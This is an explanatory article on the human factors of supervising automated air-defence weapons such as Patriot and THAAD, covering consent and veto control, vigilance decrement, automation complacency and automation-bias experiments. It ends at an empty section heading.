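# Human supervision of automated weapons: why operators miss automation errors, and how interfaces can be designed around human limits

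## What does supervising an automated weapon ask of a person?

Human supervision of automated weapons is the practice of having a person watch, approve or stop what a weapon system does largely by itself. In air defence, the standard case, an operator sits at a console showing a radar picture made up of tracks. Each track is the combat system's record of one detected object, with its position, course and assigned identity. When the computer labels a track hostile and prepares to engage it, the operator has seconds to decide whether to stop the engagement. Stopping a correct engagement may let a missile through to the people the battery protects, and allowing a mistaken one may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

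Many weapons put someone in roughly this position. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites an incomplete count of 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, though a person supervised almost all such weapons in real time. Another 50 recognised targets automatically and left a person to decide whether to attack.

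Engineers call the operator's work supervisory control, in which a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. The idea came from settings where direct control was impractical. The engineer Thomas Sheridan first considered spacecraft, whose signals can take minutes or hours to arrive, and proposed dividing control between people on the ground and computers on board. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the same division to remotely operated undersea vehicles. A supervised device has its own sensors, motors and computer and can act alone, but only for short periods and under restricted conditions. These limits matter for weapons because a supervisor can judge when to step in only if the machine's next moves are reasonably predictable, and an enemy has reason to make them less predictable.

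Supervising an automated weapon also involves more than watching it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, uses Sheridan's list of five jobs that stay with the person: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. A missile crew does much of the planning and instructing before any track appears, such as choosing an operating mode. Once a track appears, the operator has seconds to monitor and intervene, and the earlier choices limit what the operator can still do.

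### Approving a shot and vetoing one

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system can be supervised in two ways. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot's semi-automatic mode uses consent control, meaning the system fires only after the operator authorises the engagement. Its automatic mode uses veto control, meaning the system fires unless the operator halts it in time. In this mode, the operator may still abort the missile in flight.

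Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. Consent is step five and veto is step six. If a distracted or undecided operator does nothing, the missile stays put under consent control but launches under veto control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, put Patriot's veto window at about 15 seconds. They judged that too short for an operator to sort out false radar targets and also check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

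Consent control also has drawbacks. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly, and a mass attack could overwhelm a crew that tried. Requiring approval also does not guarantee a check, because an operator may simply approve whatever appears on the screen. US rules have long required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and officials have treated "a warm body" at the console as enough to satisfy it.

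### Four functions a machine can take over

A mode switch divides the work coarsely, since a machine can take over some parts of a task and leave others to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can each automate to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

In air defence, a radar gathers information by sweeping the sky and tracking the objects it detects. The computer then analyses each object's speed, course and other signs to work out whether it is a missile or an aircraft, and whose it is. One of those signs is the reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves. The US Army's older Missile Minder command system helped choose the action by recommending which unit should engage which threat. Carrying out the action means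 launching the missile and steering it to the target.

Real systems mix these levels. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles. THAAD has relatively high automation for gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action, but low automation for carrying out the action, which a person controls. In automatic mode, Patriot automates this last step as well.

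Because of this division, "a human makes the final decision" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. By the time a THAAD operator acts, the system has already collected the evidence, interpreted it and produced a proposal. If it misidentified an object during analysis, the proposal will still look sensible, because it would be right if the identification were correct. The operator can catch the error only by checking the evidence behind the identification, and may not have the time or the display to do so. The same is true of decision-support systems (software that ranks, recommends or summarises options for a person who decides), even those not connected to a weapon.

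### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of how supervising automation affects a person is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). It is mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, and it starts with the designer's attitude. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

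Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while beginners overshoot and then correct. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. By then something has already gone wrong, and the task requires more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

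The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act immediately on an automated process has had no such preparation and decides with minimal information. The *Automation* chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard requires meaningful tasks for users at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively.

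Bainbridge called monitoring an automated decision-maker "an impossible task". Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so no person can check in real time whether it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only decide whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers thought inadequate for the job.

This argument rests on other people's studies of skill and attention, and it includes no figure for how often operators fail. It also needs some adjustment for weapons, because a plant operator in doubt can often shut the process down, whereas a battery under attack has no equally safe state to fall back on. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build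 the process. Armed forces can seldom follow the advice not to build, because the attacker sets the pace. They could more easily have followed her advice on training. She argued that the most successful automated systems, which need intervention most rarely, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Hawley reports that after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army instead reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

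None of this is a reason to remove the person. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises designers for treating the variability of human performance as a liability, because few of their usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work without it. In air defence, for example, Patriot's engagement rules were what Hawley called "brittle". They coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, which the crew then had to handle. The reason to keep an operator is therefore to handle rare, hard cases, which are the ones automation leaves operators least prepared for.

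### What an intervention requires

An automation error is a wrong output from the machine, such as a missed threat, a false track, a wrong identification or a target based on outdated data. To stop one before it does harm, an operator needs five things, roughly in this order.

1. **Noticing.** Something has to draw attention to the one wrong track. Automatic control can work against this; Bainbridge pointed out that it may compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until nobody can correct it.
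2. **Understanding.** The operator has to grasp what is wrong and what the system will do next. Before one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, a commander ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, not knowing or not remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire.
3. **Authority.** The operator must be entitled to act on that understanding. After the same shootdown the US Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, so a crew could recognise an incoming missile and still have to ask permission.
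4. **Time.** The remaining window has to be long enough.
5. **A working control.** The stop command must exist, reach the weapon and take effect. For a remotely operated system this includes an unbroken communication link.

The ICRC's shorter list consists of situational awareness, enough time and a mechanism for intervening. Authority should be listed separately because a person can have all three and still not be allowed to act.

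Since every step depends on the ones before it, the probabilities multiply. Let p₁ be the chance that the operator notices the error, p₂ the chance of understanding it once noticed, and so on up to p₅. The catch rate, the share of automation errors that the operator detects in time to prevent the consequence, is then

catch rate = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

Some invented figures show the effect. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, the operator catches only 59 per cent of errors. If four steps succeed in 95 per cent of cases but there is enough time in only one case in five, the catch rate is about 16 per cent, and perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 20 per cent. Those four steps also take time themselves. Seconds spent noticing a problem leave fewer for understanding it, and a call to a higher headquarters may use up the rest. The ICRC observes that air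 defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

Stopping the machine can itself be dangerous. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and a pilot who takes over from the autopilot without clearly understanding the situation may make things worse. The ICRC also warns of a "moral buffer", by which operators shift responsibility onto a machine they see as a legitimate authority. These operators may not feel obliged to intervene even when they are fully able to.

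### Terms for what goes wrong

Situation awareness has three levels, which come from the engineer Mica Endsley: knowing what is present, what it means and what it is likely to do next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) gives the example of a tactical commander who first perceives the location and type of the forces in an area, then understands how the arrival of several enemy aircraft affects the mission, and then predicts where and how those aircraft will attack. An operator can succeed at the first level and fail at the second, seeing every track on the screen without realising that one makes no sense.

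Researchers classify operators' mistakes by what the machine did. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert, for example when the computer doesn't flag an incoming missile. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation from the machine, for example by approving an attack on a misidentified airliner. Veto control makes the distinction less clear, because an operator can accept a wrong recommendation by doing nothing. This is closer to a commission error, since the machine did make a recommendation.

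Many of these mistakes come from two habits. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, as when an operator does not look at the raw radar data. Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. An operator with this bias may look at the radar data but still accept the computer's label for what they mean. People also make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. A supervisor should aim for calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system as far as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies.

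Counting the errors an operator catches is not enough to measure any of this, as a table of possible outcomes shows. The "signal" the operator is looking for is an automation error.

| | The machine is wrong | The machine is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator intervenes** | Hit: the error goes no further | False alarm: a sound engagement stops |
| **Operator lets it run** | Miss: the error takes effect | Correct rejection: a sound engagement proceeds |

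Sensitivity is how well a person tells signal from noise, here wrong engagements from right ones. The criterion is how readily the person judges an engagement wrong and steps in. Suppose one operator stops 90 per cent of wrong engagements and 30 per cent of right ones, while another stops 70 per cent and 10 per cent. The first catches more errors, but on the usual bell-curve model the two are equally sensitive, and the first is more willing to intervene. A warning to be more suspicious can shift the criterion in an afternoon, and the crew then catches more errors but also raises more false alarms by stopping right engagements. Each false alarm may be a real missile that nobody shot down. To catch more errors without more false alarms, operators have to become better at telling right engagements from wrong ones, which requires better evidence, more skill or more time to look.

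## How well do people watch for rare failures?

Operators have to notice a mistaken engagement before they can stop it. Psychologists have studied this kind of noticing since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips marking German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews, describes these operators as extensively trained and obviously motivated. They still missed more submarines the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

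### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a much simpler version of the operators' task. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

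Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. This decline in detecting rare signals over time on watch is called the vigilance decrement. Later researchers found it with sounds and vibrations as well as sights. In many of their experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

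The size of the fall in detection varies a good deal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85 per cent to 75 in one laboratory, and from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50 in the other two. Participants in those two laboratories therefore missed nearly a third of the signals even before they began to tire.

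Mackworth also tried to prevent the fall in detection. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely, and feedback on results reduced or removed the fall. One group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply once the message arrived. Another group was told to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a supposed danger zone. This made no difference, so telling a crew that a period is dangerous may not be enough to keep them watching well.

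Some psychologists doubt that these findings apply outside the laboratory. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) discuss Hancock's argument that experimenters create the decline in detection over time by imposing a dull monitoring task on people who did not choose it. They reply that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, as do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. But they cite a study of mammogram screening that found no loss of sensitivity over time, which they link to the much higher stakes.

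Performance also depends on the kind of display. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, participants watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. When Jerison gave people three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. An air defence console with dozens of tracks may resemble Adams's displays more than Mackworth's clock. If so, the main worry is that operators will miss signals at a steady rate from the start of the shift, and breaks and shorter watches would do less to reduce those misses.

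### Depleted resources or drifting attention

One explanation of the decrement is that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, rejected the older view that monitoring is undemanding, citing people's ratings of their own workload and measures of brain activity. The depletion account predicts that performance will fall faster on harder tasks, and several experiments have found this. Sleep loss, which should leave people with fewer resources, also makes the decrement worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites further evidence from working memory, where accuracy fell more over time when the task also required people to remember locations.

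Measurements of blood flow in the brain give the depletion account mixed support. Its supporters treat blood flow as a sign of resource use, and in long watches it changes along with performance. Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007), in *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemodynamics*, measured blood flow and oxygen levels in the brain during a 12-minute watch. Neither changed, although performance fell significantly, so these measures did not pick up whatever caused the early drop.

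The rival explanation is that the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. Participants report more thoughts unrelated to the task as a watch goes on. People have also done worse on an undemanding watch than on two tasks at once, which is hard to explain if effort wears them out. More varied or engaging tasks have improved performance. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) cite two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the fall in performance. Motivation should have made less difference if people had simply run out of mental resources.

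Several theories combine the two ideas. In the resource-control account, the supply of resources stays constant, but people gradually lose the ability to keep it directed at the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) tested this and found that vigilance and executive control decline together, although Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small. In another theory, people continually weigh, often unconsciously, the value of keeping watch against the value of thinking about something else. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that, after more than 75 years of research, no single theory accounts for the vigilance decrement.

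Researchers also disagree about why watchers report fewer signals over time. Sensitivity may fall, the criterion for reporting may become stricter, or watchers may have lapses, when they are not paying attention at all. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that in many modern tasks people already raise almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion then increases misses but can barely reduce false alarms, and the standard formulas wrongly count this as a loss of sensitivity.

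McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, avoided this problem by varying the strength of the signal from trial to trial. They traced the decrement to changes in criterion, lapses and guessing, and found no loss of sensitivity. But *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports a large fall in sensitivity over an 18-minute task, which regular feedback cut from 1.09 to 0.40 standard deviations. The experiment calculated sensitivity from hits and false alarms in the usual way, so Thomson's objection may apply to it.

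Clearer evidence on the screen should help an operator whose sensitivity to failures is falling, but it does nothing during a lapse of attention.

### Rare targets and the low-prevalence effect

As well as missing targets during long watches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect in visual search research. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when the base rate, meaning the share of images that contained a tool, was 50 per cent, and 30 per cent when it was 1 per cent, although the tools were no harder to see.

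People can also miss more rare targets the longer they watch. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021) compared people who had 16 targets per block with people who had two, in blocks of just under two minutes. With frequent targets, the miss rate fell from 29 per cent in the first block and levelled off at about 17 per cent. It rose steadily with rare targets, from 40 per cent in the first block to 76 per cent in the last. That final figure is imprecise because the block had only two targets, but the gap had been clear since the fourth block.

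Part of the effect is a reasonable response to the odds. In signal detection theory, a watcher weighs how much better the evidence fits a signal than no signal. If p is the base rate of signals, and correct decisions carry no cost, the best policy is to report a signal only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a signal, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

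Suppose a watcher has fairly good sensitivity, so that signals and harmless events differ on average by two standard deviations, and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. If half of all events are signals, β is 1, and the watcher catches 84 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of harmless events. If one event in a hundred is a signal, β is 99, and the same watcher, with the same sensitivity, catches about 10 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on about one in 2,000 harmless events.

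The criterion moves back when misses are treated as more serious. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the watcher in the example should again catch 84 per cent of failures, but would also stop 16 per cent of harmless events. An air defence operator can't easily accept that many false alarms, because each one would stop a sound engagement.

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the share of targets between 2 and 36 per cent, and both correct detections and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Craig (1978) proposed that a similar adjustment explains much of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections over the course of a watch. On this account, people begin a watch expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies.

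These expectations persist after training. People who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the test. This is one argument for planting test targets among real ones.

### Watching automation while doing other work

In most of these experiments, people searched for the signal themselves. Someone supervising an automated weapon usually checks a machine's search while doing other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this arrangement in two experiments with 40 participants, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*.

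The participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to simultaneously keep the aircraft on course by hand, manage its fuel, and supervise an automated routine that monitored its systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

The experimenters controlled the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants reliability stayed constant, at either about 88 per cent or a little over half. For others it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with variable reliability caught 82 per cent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

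When supervising the routine was their only task, participants caught about 97 per cent of its failures, whether or not its reliability varied. This rules out the simplest explanation of the poor result, that the failures were hard to see. When participants had other work to do, they gave less attention to a routine whose reliability was constant. Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first experimental evidence that automation complacency harms performance.

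In that experiment, even the better routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so participants had repeated reminders that it could fail. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once. About half the participants working on multiple tasks caught the failure. A single failure is closer to what a weapons operator faces, since the system may work correctly for months before it makes a dangerous mistake.

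An earlier experiment had found no such effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave participants a two-hour simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that warned of conflicting courses. The aid failed twice, once early in the session and once late. Participants who had used it were somewhat slower to respond to the first failure, but overall they detected the conflicts about as well as those who had worked without it. Participants in the experiment had only the traffic to watch, so the result agrees with the 97 per cent detection rate that Parasuraman and colleagues found for a single task.

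None of these rates can be applied to a weapons crew, because the participants were volunteers doing a simplified task for an hour or two with nothing at risk. A trained crew might catch more failures because it knows its equipment and has strong reasons to pay attention, or fewer because the automation errors it faces are much rarer and often ambiguous. Mackworth's radar operators missed submarines despite having both training and motive. The experiments are better evidence for the conditions that make people miss failures, such as competing tasks and steady reliability, than for how many failures a given crew would miss.

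### How a more reliable machine can lower the catch rate

These findings suggest that improving a machine may lead its operator to watch it less closely. As errors become rarer, the operator has less reason to expect one and less to gain from looking. An operator with other work will sensibly spend time where it achieves more. Both effects grow stronger the longer the machine runs without a visible mistake.

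The 1993 experiment is weaker evidence for this paradox than it first appears. It compared constant with variable reliability, and the constant group included people with poor automation as well as people with good automation. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested the level of reliability directly. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and over three sessions they also had to catch a single failure of the automation. They were worse at detecting failures when the system was more reliable. This result and the low-prevalence effect make the paradox credible, although its size will vary with the task.

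Whether it makes the whole system less safe is a matter of arithmetic. If a machine produces N outputs, a share e of them wrong, and the operator's catch rate is c, then

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 (1 per cent) are wrong. An operator who catches 82 per cent of errors misses about 2, and one who catches 33 per cent misses about 7. The table adds a less reliable machine and a much more reliable one. Both catch rates come from the 1993 experiment and are used here only for illustration.

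| Share of outputs wrong | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 82% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 82% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 33% | 6.7 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 33% | 1.3 |

An upgrade that halves a machine's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent also halves the number of errors the operator misses, provided the operator still catches the same share. If the catch rate drops from 82 to 33 per cent, the number missed nearly doubles, from 3.6 to 6.7 per 1,000 cases. A tenfold improvement would still be worth having, since the operator would miss only 1.3 errors per 1,000 cases even at the lower catch rate. At these two catch rates, the error rate must fall by a factor of about 3.7 to break even. Buyers who assume that the catch rate will stay the same will therefore overestimate the benefit of a better machine.

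The calculation also assumes that the error rate is constant. In use, it may rise without warning, such as when an enemy changes tactics. An operator who has learned to expect one error in a thousand then has to notice the change. Most research on how people perceive an automated system's reliability has measured their trust in it or their willingness to take its advice. Much less research has examined how far reliability must fall during a watch before the operator decides that something is wrong.

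### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Some safety researchers think the word "complacency" does more harm than good. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) called it a folk label that sounds like an explanation but only renames the error. After an accident, investigators know which indication mattered, see that the operator did not act on it, and conclude that the operator was complacent. The only evidence for the complacency is then the miss it is supposed to explain, and no finding could disprove the diagnosis. The diagnosis also directs attention to the operator's character and away from the design of the job.

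Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* that concepts of this kind are scientifically useful because researchers can define and measure them separately from the outcome, and can use them to make predictions that might fail. The 1993 experiment fits that description. The experimenters changed the reliability of the automation and the number of tasks, and observed that detection changed with them, rather than guessing at an operator's state of mind after an accident.

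Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, pointed out that a person with several tasks can't look at everything at once, so even someone who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. A miss therefore doesn't prove that the person checked too seldom. To show that, a researcher needs to know how often the person looked, and how often they should have looked given the machine's error rate and their other work. The 33 per cent catch rate shows that supervision was poor, but not whether the participants were careless or had more to watch than anyone could manage.

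This matters most when investigators call a real crew complacent. A finding of complacency after a shootdown is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism unless investigators have a record of how often the operator checked the tracks and some account of how often other duties left time to check them.

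## Why do operators accept wrong advice they could have checked?

An operator who watches the screen closely can still act on a wrong recommendation, even when evidence against it is visible on the same screen and checking would take a few seconds. Psychologists have repeatedly reproduced this kind of mistake, called a commission error, since the 1990s. The experiment that later writers on weapons and AI often cite used student volunteers.

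### The flight simulator experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA evidently describes the same experiment in more detail. The report's error rates match those in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the 1999 paper.

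Eighty undergraduates flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

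The session contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent) of the same six. Both groups had the same gauges and faced the same events, so the aid probably caused the extra misses.

Participants followed the aid's wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, or an average of 3.92 out of six. This figure has no comparison group, since people without an aid have no instructions to follow.

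Participants made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they put it at about 81 per cent for announcing events and 82 per cent for giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. Errors were more common among those who believed that following the aid made them more accurate, and among those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map.

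The aid improved performance overall but created errors that people without it hardly ever made. According to the NASA report, participants with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The abstract of the published article says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the six events the aid failed to announce but not of the full 100.

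Later accounts have also overstated the result. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that 39 of 40 participants made commission errors and that they "almost always" followed incorrect directives. The NASA report analyses 39 aided participants, 38 of whom made at least one commission error. That difference is trivial, but "almost always" is wrong. Nearly everyone followed a wrong instruction at least once, but people differed widely in how often they did so. The report's percentages imply that nine people followed all six wrong instructions, nine followed five, and ten followed two or fewer.

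Experienced professional pilots have made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper checklists.

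### Three routes to the same error

An operator who obeys a wrong instruction may not have looked at the other evidence, or may have looked without taking it in, as people do when they read a page while thinking about something else. The operator may also have understood the evidence and still given the machine's advice more weight. A record that the operator obeyed does not show which of these happened.

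These mechanisms call for different remedies. Making the evidence easier to reach should help an operator who does not look at it, but not one who has seen it and trusts the machine more than the evidence. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" reflects a misunderstanding of such errors, and that the favoured responses, training and changes to procedure, do not address all the causes of these errors.

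Skitka tested whether people give the machine too much weight when they know what both it and a second source indicate. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was, varied the figures, and asked which engine they would shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When the sources differed in reliability, most people followed the more reliable one. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also produced averages close to zero.

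Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed the aid because they failed to check the gauges. The scenarios count against the idea that people systematically prefer a computer's word. But describing the evidence to participants ensures that they both look at it and take it in, so the scenarios don't reveal whether people in the simulator failed to look at the gauges or looked without taking in the readings.

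The students did show a different bias, towards action. In the power plant scenario, they tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, averaging 0.36 when that was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. The simulator's aid consistently recommended doing something, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or something else, so part of the 65 per cent may reflect a preference for acting. Operators face a similar choice when a weapon recommends an engagement.

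Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to separating the mechanisms. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants had to click on each reading they needed to check it, so the computer logged which readings each person had opened.

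In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 participants working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify. Seven of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one necessary check, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed and still accepted a diagnosis that those readings clearly contradicted.

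Judging by the timing of their clicks, participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests they had not noticed anything odd.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what such people had seen. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire asked which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven participants accepted the diagnosis.

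| Mechanism | Opened all the necessary readings? | Reported them correctly? | Cases among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No | Does not apply | 6 |
| Looking without taking it in | Yes | No | 4 |
| Giving the machine more weight | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Three of the four people who had looked at the evidence without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were correct, but it was actually much lower. The one person who knew about the contradiction followed the aid anyway and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 participants who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

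Eleven cases are too few for reliable proportions, and the questions came after the decision. Someone who had seen the low flow and dismissed it might later remember it as normal, which would put the case in the wrong row of the table. A click also shows that a reading was open, but the person may not have looked at it.

Eye tracking can help identify operators who never looked at the evidence, but researchers still have to question the others to learn whether they missed it or dismissed it. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which airline pilots looked at the indicator showing their autopilot's mode and still made errors about the mode. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, make the general point that looking directly at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. They add that operators can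 be aware of information they have not looked at directly.

Operators also check less thoroughly when checking takes more effort. In the first life-support experiment, participants made 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, but 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Participants whose aid was the most automated skipped the most steps in these harder checks.

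On this evidence, most commission errors in the laboratory come from failures of attention, and few from a deliberate decision to trust the machine. The gauges and readings in these experiments were unambiguous, so anyone who took them in had little reason to follow the aid's wrong advice. Deliberate trust may be more common in air defence, where a radar track can fit both an airliner and an attacker, which gives the operator more reason to defer to the computer.

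### Does knowing about AI help?

If inattention causes many of these errors, people who better understand a machine's limits might check its advice more carefully. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

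After five practice rounds with feedback, each respondent judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully obscured. Respondents who received advice got it from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their first answer or switch. The survey described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and the advice was right or wrong at random. These three factors gave eight conditions, and a ninth offered no advice.

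Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single index. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. That chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that people with the least background are somewhat averse to AI, people with a little rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

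The curve measures willingness to change an answer rather than bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted switches whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more wrong advice, or that they rejected more advice of every kind. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to roughly 0.9, and only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

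### West Point cadets and civilians

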